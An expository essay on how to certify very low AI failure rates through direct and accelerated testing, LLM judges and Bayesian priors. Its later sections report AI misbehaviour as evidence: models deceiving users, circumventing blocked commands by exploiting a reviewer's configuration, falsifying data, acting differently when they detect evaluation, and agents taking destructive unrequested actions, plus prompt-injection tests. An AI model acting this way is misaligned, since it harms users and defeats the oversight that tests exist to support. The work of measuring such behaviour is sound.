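# Certifying Very Low Failure Rates of AI Systems from Accelerated Testing

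## Very low failure rates and the idea of accelerated testing

Accelerated testing is a family of methods for measuring how rarely something fails without waiting for failures in normal use. Engineers make failures happen sooner by adding stress, planting faults or choosing unusually difficult cases, then use the results to estimate the failure rate in normal use. These methods were developed for hardware, but developers of AI systems have begun to face the same problem, because some failures ought to be so rare that no test of practical size would contain one.

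A failure here is a behavior, defined in advance, that the system's makers claim will almost never occur. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, which is the amount of use, measured for example in hours of flight, miles of driving or queries to a chatbot. When uses are separate, as queries are, the rate is the probability that a single use fails. A failure rate applies only to particular conditions of use, meaning the mix of inputs and surroundings that the system encounters in deployment. Very rare failures come from inputs and chance outputs that make up a tiny share of all use.

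Even a very low failure rate matters when a system is used at large scale. At one failure per million queries, a service that answers a billion queries a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, which would mean 2,500 failures daily at the same rate. The service has grown since, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reported in July 2026. Aviation adopted similar reasoning much earlier. Critical aircraft systems are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure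 in just one of their many systems.

Direct testing means running the system on samples from its conditions of use and counting failures. To support a failure rate below *p* at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials with no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, for self-driving cars, that 95% confidence means only that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. A claim of one failure in a million queries therefore requires about 3 million queries without a failure. ChatGPT received that many in under two minutes in mid-2025, but those queries came after release, when failures reach real users, and someone would still have to judge every answer. A claim of one failure in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000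 years.

### The argument that testing cannot reach such rates

In the early 1990s two pairs of researchers argued that the obstacle was one of principle. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* about computers that control aircraft and reactors. They called a system ultrareliable if it failed less than once in 10 million hours. Their standard example is a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but budgets in the field rarely allowed more than ten copies.

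Butler and Finelli then examined ways around this arithmetic. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 after six bug removals. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those figures and extended it. On that trend, the program would meet the flight-computer target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

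Redundancy looks more promising, but almost all of its benefit depends on failures being independent. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the three versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two err on the same input. If each version errs once in a million inputs, and the errors are independent, two will coincide about three times in a trillion. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, coincident errors were much more common than independence predicts. A long test with no joint failures would not establish independence either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at 10⁻⁷. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and a tester who took this as proof of independence would claim a rate more than 300 times too low. They conclude that experiments at moderate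 failure rates can refute a model of how failures combine but can never confirm it for the ultrareliable range. Of their arguments, this one bears most heavily on accelerated testing, which always relies on some model to extrapolate from observable failure rates to rates too low to observe.

Littlewood and Strigini made a parallel argument in Bayesian terms, treating the failure rate as uncertain and updating a prior belief about it with test results. For an observer with no useful prior belief, *t* hours without failure leave an even chance that the next *t* hours will also pass without one. To reach a median time to failure of a billion hours, such an observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours. A prior belief can shorten the test substantially only if it is very strong. Someone who wants a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must more or less believe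 in the million before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources for such a belief, including the record of the development method, mathematical proof and models of the system's structure. Each helped somewhat, but even in combination they fell well short of the requirements.

This argument applies less widely than some readers thought. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that other writers cited them for fixed limits such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had only shown how each kind of evidence reaches a limit and that this limit varies from system to system. Butler and Finelli also worked out when testing is feasible. If one test takes a tenth of a second, their target needs over a million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one that receives an input a day,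 and 16 days for one that receives an input a month. They set the slower systems aside because flight control systems receive inputs frequently, and because checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

Some uses of AI models do resemble the slow system. A model that someone consults once a day, for example, can answer thousands of test queries in an hour. Faster testing saves calendar time but doesn't reduce the number of failure-free trials needed, which is still 3/*p*. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but they expected the weak point to become the test equipment and the judge, meaning whatever decides that an output counts as a failure.

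### Three ways to see failures sooner

To need fewer than 3/*p* trials, a tester has to make failures more frequent per trial, and one way is to raise the stress. An engineer runs a component hotter or under a heavier load than in service, records how soon it fails, and uses a physical law to convert the result to service conditions. For heat this is often the Arrhenius law, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature. If units fail 100 times as often in the oven as in service, the acceleration factor (the ratio of the two rates) is 100, and an hour in the oven is equivalent to 100 hours of use. This works when failure depends smoothly on a stress that the engineer can identify. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software has such a stress. Its failures come from specific and unobvious combinations of events, and even for something that does resemble stress, such as the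 load on an operating system, they found no clear understanding of how it affects behaviour. Longer or more hostile prompts are perhaps the nearest equivalent for a language model, and the same doubt applies to them.

A second method, fault injection, applies to systems with safeguards. The tester plants many faults and counts how many get through. The share that the safeguards detect or contain is called their coverage. Suppose that natural faults arise once in 10,000 tasks and that the safeguards miss one planted fault in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one uncontained fault in 10 million tasks, and the tester can reach this estimate with tens of thousands of trials instead of tens of millions. The estimate is sound only if the safeguards miss natural faults about as often as planted ones. If the planted faults are cruder and therefore easier to catch, the estimated failure rate will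 be too low.

The remaining method, importance sampling, changes the test inputs and leaves the system alone. The tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result by the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a type of prompt makes up one in a million real queries but one in ten test prompts. Of 10,000 test prompts, about 1,000 are of this type. If 50 of them cause a failure, and no other prompts do, each failure receives a weight of one in 100,000, and the estimated failure rate in normal use is 5 in 100 million. Red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave, lacks this weighting, so it can find many failures without establishing their rate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that when the behaviour is very rare, a search may find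 nothing even though the danger remains. The center hopes to estimate such risks from a network's internal structure, but reported that its methods had not yet surpassed importance sampling in experiments.

All three methods need a justified link from the failure rate under test to the normal rate, and any error in that link carries over directly to the estimate. A tester who observes no failure in 3 million accelerated trials, and believes the acceleration factor to be 1,000, will claim a rate below one in a billion. If the factor is really 10, the same data support only a rate below one in 10 million. The test results would look identical in both cases. A system can also have several failure modes with different causes, and the acceleration may not affect some of them. For those modes the factor is 1, and the test supports only a bound of one in a million, the same as direct testing would.

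### Wear and design faults

Whether the link can be justified depends a good deal on why the system fails. Hardware wears out, breaks, or suffers random damage from its surroundings, as when a stray particle corrupts a memory cell. A design fault, by contrast, is present in every copy from the start and has no effect until an input triggers it. As Butler and Finelli put it, software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and its failures appear random because of the stream of inputs. The failure rate of such a system therefore depends on both the fault and the conditions of use. The rate for any one fault can be extremely low. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

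Hardware reliability methods were developed for wear and random damage. According to Littlewood and Strigini, certifiers traditionally estimated hardware's reliability against physical failures only and ignored its design. They consider this sometimes reasonable, because simple designs that changed little between generations were plausibly "almost certainly" correct. No one can claim that about a large neural network, and Zhao and colleagues observe that we lack the ability to prove the design of machine-learning components correct, so certification depends more on testing.

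Most failures of a language model with fixed weights (the numbers set by training) are design failures. The servers can break, but the model does not wear out, and running the servers hotter would reveal nothing about how it answers a rare prompt. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may lead to a failure on one rollout (one sampled run) and not on the next. But the weights and the input still determine the probability of failure, which is the same for every copy. Running ten thousand copies lets a tester try more inputs per hour, but does not protect against a fault they all share.

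AI systems also have advantages for the tester. A burnt-out component can't be tested again, but anyone with access to a model can copy it exactly, choose its inputs, and replay a failing input as often as they like. This makes biased sampling a more natural way to accelerate tests of AI systems than heat is for hardware. But AI systems also pose a problem that hardware doesn't. The Alignment Research Center describes a possible model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test and causes harm otherwise. Such a model would fail less often during testing, so the results would underestimate its failure rate in normal use.

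### Estimates and certificates

An estimate is a best guess at the failure rate and may be too high or too low. A certificate here means a claim that other people can rely on. It gives an upper bound on the failure rate under stated conditions of use, at a stated confidence and given assumptions that someone has written down and defended. After 3 million queries with no failures, the simplest estimate of the rate is zero, but a certificate can only put the rate below one in a million, at 95% confidence.

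The gap widens when an estimate relies on a model of the failure process. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features of a network to be active at once. If each is active one time in a hundred, multiplying gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. This treats the features as independent, the same assumption that failed for Knight and Leveson's programs. That may be tolerable for the center's purpose, since it wants to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one and expects their rates to differ so widely that a rough estimate would do. Such an estimate could help a developer decide which model to examine more closely, but it could not support a certificate without separate grounds for assuming independence.

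Civil aviation has required lower failure probabilities than the available evidence could demonstrate. Strigini (2025) recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim as fact that it had met a required probability of one in a billion per flight. Littlewood and Strigini report that the industry's software guidelines set no numerical requirement for software errors, on the ground that no method of estimating them deserved enough confidence. The guidelines required good practice and documentation instead. Strigini grants that scheduled flying has nevertheless been remarkably safe. But approval under these guidelines is based on how the software was built and does not establish how often it fails.

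A certificate based on an accelerated test must account for both statistical doubt and doubt about the link between test and operation. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini recommend expressing both as probabilities. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in a bound if the acceleration factor is right, and 90% confident in the factor. Without evidence that the bound would hold even if the factor were wrong, the assessor can be only about 86% confident in the bound, and more failure-free trials could not raise this above 90%.

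## Stating the claim: what counts as a failure, per what, and under which conditions

A testable claim specifies, before testing starts, what counts as a failure and how severe it is, the unit of exposure, the conditions of use, the target rate and the confidence level. It also identifies the exact version of the system, including its prompts, tools and safeguards. A developer's promise that a coding agent "almost never does anything destructive" is too vague to test. Two testers could watch the same thousand sessions and disagree about whether overwriting a scratch file was destructive, or whether to count sessions or commands.

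Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses a "reliability triangle" to show that a claim is valid only with a failure definition, an operational envelope and documented evidence. The operational envelope is the conditions of use, which cover the intended users, the inputs, the tools and any adversarial conditions. Evidence gathered under one definition or envelope does not transfer to another. It also applies only to the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt or tool means retesting whatever it affects. This matters within weeks because software changes so fast. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the version numbers of the two coding agents it compares, and warns that a newer release of the competitor's safeguard could already change the results.

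Writers on AI reliability define "failure" very differently. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) counts any deviation from expected performance. That definition suits outages of an online service, which the paper studies using public status data, but it is too broad for certifying very low rates. Clumsy answers would so heavily outnumber disasters that the total would be almost useless for judging how often disasters occur. Pan and colleagues observe that agents' failures are mostly benign and occasionally catastrophic. As a simple measure of risk, they multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, but a single catastrophe can dominate that average, and a small test will probably miss it. It is safer to set a severity threshold and make a separate claim about failures above it.

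The definition should also cover how the system reached its result. For Pan and colleagues, an agent that gets the right answer through an unauthorized action has failed, while one that stops and asks for help has not. They sort failures into four levels: a component such as the model gives a wrong output; the agent's working loop breaks down, for instance through endless retries; the agent acts beyond its authority; or a network of agents and its human oversight fail together. They apply standard engineering tools, including a table of possible failures with their causes, warning signs and controls, and a reporting system that links each failure to a repair. Only part of this has been tried on field data, and the field rates they calculate are for self-driving cars. They acknowledge that no public repository yet records both agents' failures and their exposure, meaning how much the agents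 were used.

Conditions of use are easy to get wrong because the most useful tests often represent normal use poorly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a GPT-5 model gave acceptable answers in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 8% failure rate is useful for comparing models, but it does not establish the rate in normal use, and neither does a count of failures from red-teaming.

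### Chance over inputs and chance over outputs

A language model's failure rate depends both on which inputs arrive and on which output the model samples for each. If *P(x)* is the probability that input *x* arrives, and *r(x)* is the probability that the model's output for it is a failure, the failure rate is the sum of *P(x)r(x)* over all inputs. Very different models can have the same sum, as in these two invented cases:

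| | A few very bad inputs | A uniform small risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries at risk | 1 in 100,000 | All |
| Chance of failure on each query at risk | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| Average failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of seeing a failure in a million queries, with one output each | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 queries, with 1,000 outputs each | 1% | 63% |

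Both tests in the table use a million outputs. Repeatedly sampling 1,000 random queries is nearly useless for the first model, because they will probably include none of the bad ones. The tester needs many different inputs, or a way to find the bad type. For the second model, searching for bad inputs doesn't help, and the tester needs more outputs or a way to make rare outputs more common. The 3/*p* rule for direct testing is safe in both cases only if every trial uses a freshly drawn input. A user who sends a bad query to the first model 20 times has an 88% chance of a failure, compared with one in 50,000 for 20 attempts with the second.

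Real models can mix the two patterns. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to extract banking details. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For many requests, the risk per answer was low but not zero. Rewording a request without any hostile trick could also shift its risk by several orders of magnitude, so test prompts written by researchers may have different failure rates from the prompts that users type. Since every request in the set was harmful, these percentages describe the risk once someone has made such a request. A claim about ordinary use would also require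 an estimate of how often people make them.

A security test that Anthropic commissioned shows how much the distinction can change a bound. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, built 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an agent, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But if each attack either nearly always works or nearly always fails, the repeats add little information, and the bound is closer to the 4% that 72 trials would give. Both bounds also assume that the scenarios are a random sample of attacks, which no one can guarantee when attackers adapt.

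### When the judge is wrong

People cannot read millions of outputs, so the judge in a large test is usually another language model. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one good output in 10,000. In 3 million outputs, it will flag about 300 good ones, while only about three are real failures. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates that when 1% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts violent re-arrest must flag real cases at least 99 times as often as the others for half of its flags to be right. At a failure rate of one in a million, the necessary ratio is about a million, but a judge that flags 80% of failures and one good output in 10,000 has a ratio of only 8,000.

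Statisticians have a standard correction for the judge's errors. Let *f* be the share of all outputs that the judge flags, *b* the share of good outputs that it flags, and *s* the share of real failures that it flags (its sensitivity). The true failure rate is then (*f* − *b*)/(*s* − *b*). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates *b* and *s* from a smaller, human-labelled set of outputs and widens the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same relation into a certification test. The test certifies a failure rate below *α* only if the judge's flag rate is below *b* + (*s* − *b*)*α* by a margin that depends on the sizes of the human-labelled and judge-labelled samples.

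The correction works at moderate failure rates, such as the 25% limit in Feng and colleagues' illustration, which uses 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. It becomes impractical at one in a million. The judge above would flag 100.8 outputs per million from a system exactly at the limit and 100 per million from a flawless one, so telling them apart requires extremely precise knowledge of *b*. By Feng and colleagues' formula, people would have to label over 400 million good outputs before even a flawless system had a 50% chance of passing at 95% confidence. Having people read 3 million outputs directly would take far less work.

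A more practical remedy is to recheck every flag by hand. The 300 false flags then take some labour to review but do not enter the estimate. Reviewers and the judge must both apply the claim's definition of failure. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human reviewers examined 25 flags that looked like false alarms and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a real factual error other than the planted one the test was counting. Two others were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear.

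Rechecking flagged outputs does not find the failures that the judge missed. A judge that misses 20% of failures will make a true rate of one in a million look like 0.8 in a million. To measure how often the judge misses failures, a tester needs a collection of known failures, because a random sample of unflagged outputs would contain almost none. These can come from past incidents, red-teaming and deliberately written examples. If the judge flags 80 of 100 known failures, the tester can be 97.5% confident that it catches at least 71% of failures like these. If there are then no confirmed failures in *n* outputs, the 97.5% upper bound on the true rate is 3.7/(0.71*n*). The combined confidence is at least 95%. To certify a rate below one in a million, the tester therefore needs about 5.2 million outputs instead of 3 million.

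However, known failures are usually scarce. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A small or unsuitable collection can also mislead in ways the interval doesn't reflect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the labelled examples and the outputs under test can bias the correction in ways the paper's proposed checks don't detect.

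The mismatch can be severe when the judge does not flag a whole type of failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The judge had often detected problems, such as the agent mishandling a customer's confirmation, but its scoring form had no suitable category for them, and the final check did not use its scores anyway. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard correction cannot recover a true rate from zero flags. The missed defects were found only because people read conversations that had not been flagged.

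Human judgments need checking too. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors in the human labels carry over into the judge's measured error rates. If reviewers disagree as often as those clinicians did, a bound of one in a million would depend mostly on whose ratings were used. A claim about very rare failures therefore needs a definition of failure that careful reviewers almost always apply the same way, and a rule for settling disputed cases.

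### The unit of exposure

The same behaviour can have very different rates depending on the unit. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. These figures describe users' distress rather than the model's failures, but failure rates also depend on the unit. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each tool call (each command it runs or service it contacts), and a task takes 200 calls, about one task in 5,000 will fail. For a chatbot whose answers average 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), one failure per million answers is the same as one per 500 million tokens, so the lower per-token rate does not mean the system is safer.

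Converting a failure rate from one unit to another by multiplication assumes that every step carries the same risk and that failures do not cluster. Long agent tasks may violate both assumptions, since an agent that misreads its instructions early can act on the mistake many times. It is therefore better to test whole tasks and state the rate per task, while also recording tool calls and hours because tasks change in length. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent was working autonomously for longer. If the average session doubles in length while the risk per tool call stays constant, the failure rate per session also doubles, even with the same model.

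Counts of incidents with no exposure are not rates at all. Pan and colleagues show this with California's records of disengagements, in which a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. The records cover four companies from December 2017 to November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

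Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles while Zoox's drove roughly 100,000. Even these rates don't establish which car was safest. A disengagement is not a crash, and the count misses dangerous driving in which no one took over. The companies may also have driven on different kinds of road. Pan and colleagues also found that Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Once they allowed for this extra variation, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement of 2% a month from zero.

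Published figures for AI agents can lack a denominator in less obvious ways. Anthropic re-graded coding sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate over all sessions depends on how many the system flags. If unflagged sessions contain no such harm, the overall rate is 100 times higher when the system flags one session in ten than when it flags one in 1,000. The comparison between the two modes could also change if the system flags them at different rates.

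### A testable claim for a coding agent

The developer can turn its promise that the agent "almost never does anything destructive" into a claim by first deciding what to count. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes incidents of agents deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempting to alter a production database. For its re-graded sessions, Anthropic graded severity from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible local action and 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The developer could define a failure as a completed action of severity 7 or more that the user did not explicitly request. Under this definition, an attempt that a safeguard blocks is not a failure of the whole system,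 although it would be a failure of the model alone.

The unit could be a task, which runs from a user's request until the agent hands back control. For the conditions of use, the developer might draw tasks at random from a month of real requests and reproduce them in isolated copies of the original systems, with equivalent permissions and credentials. Hostile web pages need an explicit decision. If the sample contains only ordinary pages, the claim should exclude deliberate attacks. The target depends on scale and on what the developer can tolerate. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean a serious failure about every ten days. The claim might then read:

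> Version 4.2 of the agent, with the listed model, prompts, tools, permission settings and safeguards, fails in fewer than one task in 100,000, at 95% confidence, on tasks like those employees gave it in September 2026, excluding deliberate attacks. A failure is a completed action of severity 7 or higher that the user did not explicitly request.

The developer must also specify how to recognize a failure. Where possible, a program should decide from records, for example by comparing a database before and after the task. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their authorized limits, uses mechanically verified violations as a lower bound and adds a judge's estimate of the rest. Here a program could list every deletion outside the working folder, a judge could assess how severe each deletion was and whether the user had asked for it, and people could recheck each flagged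 deletion.

If this procedure catches 80 of 100 known failures, and those failures are representative, about 520,000 tasks with no confirmed failure would support the claim. Ten or more confirmed failures would refute it, because a system exactly at the limit would produce that many less than 5% of the time. One to nine would be inconclusive, and the developer should decide before the test begins whether to test further or withhold release in that case.

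## What direct testing and prior evidence can support

The 3/*p* rule for direct testing follows from the probability of seeing no failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on every trial and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure therefore give a bound of about 3%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

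Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, used the same formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than 5% of under-age customers, it must catch about 60 of them in a row. For a limit of 0.2%, it must catch about 1,500. They call the formula a rule of thumb because some faces are harder to judge than others. As with prompts of uneven risk, this variation doesn't affect the result if every trial is a fresh random draw from the people who will use the tills, but it does matter when the tester chooses the mix, as they did in one example by taking equal numbers from each year of age.

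The bound therefore assumes that the tester draws trials at random from the conditions of use and that the outcome of one trial does not change the chance of failure on the next. It also assumes that the tester does not change the system after seeing the results. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the software's threshold after the test, just high enough to catch every under-age face, and acknowledge that this can make the software look too reliable. A model can look too reliable for the same reason if its developer keeps repairing it until it passes a fixed set of prompts.

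A failure during the test does not necessarily defeat the claim, but it raises the number of trials. With *k* failures, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer is 5%. These are the trials needed at 95% confidence, rounded:

| Target failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 7,800 |
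| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 78,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 780,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 7.8 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 78 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 630 million | 780 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 7.8 billion |

The longer tests can be worth running, because a system has to be much better than the target failure rate to have a good chance of passing the shortest one. If its true rate is half the target, it has a 22% chance of passing with no failures allowed and a 46% chance with three allowed. At a tenth of the target, the chances are 74% and 99%. The tester has to choose the column in advance. If the tester plans for no failures but extends the test to the length in the next column after seeing one, a system exactly at the target rate will pass 7.6% of the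 time instead of 5%.

### Zero failures in published tests of language models

Laboratories often report that a model never misbehaved in some test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, point out that zero is not a rate. It does give an upper bound if the laboratory states the number of trials. The bounds below assume that the trials were independent and that the judge missed nothing:

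| What nobody observed | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misgrading by a version of o4-mini | 2,800 rollouts | 0.11% |
| Deception by an o1-series model, other than to satisfy the user | 102,443 answers | 0.003% |
| Behaviour by GPT-6 Astra that formed part of a broader misaligned plan | 54,218 simulated tasks | 0.006% |
| Falsified data from Astra after an explanation of the harm | 20,000 runs | 0.015% |
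| A hostile email hijacking an agent built on Astra | 100 rollouts, each with 166 attacks | 3% per rollout |

Reichherzer and colleagues report the o4-mini result from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues on training against scheming. The result supports a misgrading rate below about 0.1% in that evaluation. A model that misgraded once in 2,000 rollouts on average would still have had a one-in-four chance of showing no misgrading.

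The o1 test was far larger, but its result is harder to interpret. OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o, another of its models, to check o1's answers to synthetic prompts, and the reasoning behind them, for signs that o1 was deceiving users. The monitor flagged 180 answers, or just under 0.2%, so the test did find failures. In 91 of them, o1 had imagined a policy and withheld information because of it. In 43, it had made something up, often a reference, and apparently knew it was doing so. OpenAI found no case in which o1 set out to deceive for any reason other than satisfying the user's request, so the zero applies only to that kind of deception.

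At face value, that puts the rate of such deception below one in 34,000. But the monitor's accuracy, 92% on a small set of examples, is not enough to work out what share of deliberate deception it misses. If it misses half, the bound doubles to one in 17,000. The test gives no bound on deception that leaves no trace in the written reasoning or the answer. The answers also came from o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, and no real user wrote the prompts.

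OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports several more tests with no observed failures. In one test, OpenAI counted attempts to get around a refusal after a second model had blocked a command as unsafe. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of rollouts at its highest reasoning effort, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in the reviewing model's configuration. Astra never tried, a result that Reichherzer and colleagues quote as 0.0%. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of rollouts, which is needed to calculate an upper bound on Astra's true rate. The 0.3% figure implies roughly 300 rollouts or more for Sol. If Astra had only 300, its true rate could be as high as 1%.

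The comparison with Sol is still informative, but Astra's result of zero failures did not hold even for similar restrictions. When the barrier was an error message or a policy notice instead of a reviewer, Astra tried to work around it in 19% of rollouts. OpenAI cautions that a test without failures does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

The 54,218 tasks most closely resemble real use, because OpenAI's staff had given them to its coding agent. OpenAI replayed each task with Astra, using another model to simulate the tools' responses, and a monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor graded 34 tasks 3 or higher, which gives an upper bound of 0.083% on the rate of such flags. It graded none 4, which indicates a broader misaligned plan. The bound in the table is only weak evidence that such plans are absent, because nobody knows how many real cases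 the monitor would catch. OpenAI reports that a grade of 4 has only ever appeared as a false alarm or in artificial tests of the monitor.

A small change in the prompt can invalidate a bound on the failure rate. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels. Astra did so in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and in 17 of 10,000 runs without the explanation. The second rate is more than ten times the upper bound from the first prompt. Apollo gave even these low rates little weight, partly because in about half of the samples at its highest effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even a large number of trials does not represent the conditions of use.

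As with Trajectory Labs' repeated attacks, the bound for the hostile emails depends on what counts as an independent trial. OpenAI sent the agent 500 emails in each of 100 rollouts, including 166 attacks per rollout. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. The bound is 0.018% per attack email if the attacks are independent, but the emails in a rollout share one context, and an agent that detects one attack may be more likely to resist the rest. Treating each rollout as one trial instead gives the 3% bound in the table.

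### The miles needed to test a self-driving car

None of these bounds is close to one in a million, and calculations for road deaths show most clearly how much testing a bound that low would require. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues report that a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation found that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as human drivers. Waymo, the company with the most experience, had driven a little over 20 million miles by 2020.

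Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, there would be about 54 deaths at the human rate and about 43 at the lower rate. Chance alone commonly changes a count of that size by six or seven, so a shorter test could not reliably distinguish the two rates. Cars that are 20% safer would also probably fail the shorter test, because they would have only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

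### Adding prior evidence

A tester usually knows something about a system before testing it. A car may have a simple emergency-braking system that engineers have checked by conventional methods, and similar systems may have a good record. The Bayesian approach that Littlewood and Strigini used can include this knowledge, but its standard form requires a prior over all possible failure rates. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, given both the prior and the test.

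Nobody has well-founded beliefs about every possible failure rate, so assessors tend to pick a convenient prior distribution, and its shape adds assumptions they never meant to make. This matters little when the data contain many failures, but when there are none, the conclusion can depend heavily on the chosen distribution.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor specify only part of a prior distribution. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states a prior confidence *q* that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal *g*, and a lower bound on the failure rate that no car could beat. Zhao and colleagues set this bound at one death in 10¹⁵ miles because tyres and engines can fail catastrophically. Among all the priors consistent with these two statements, the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

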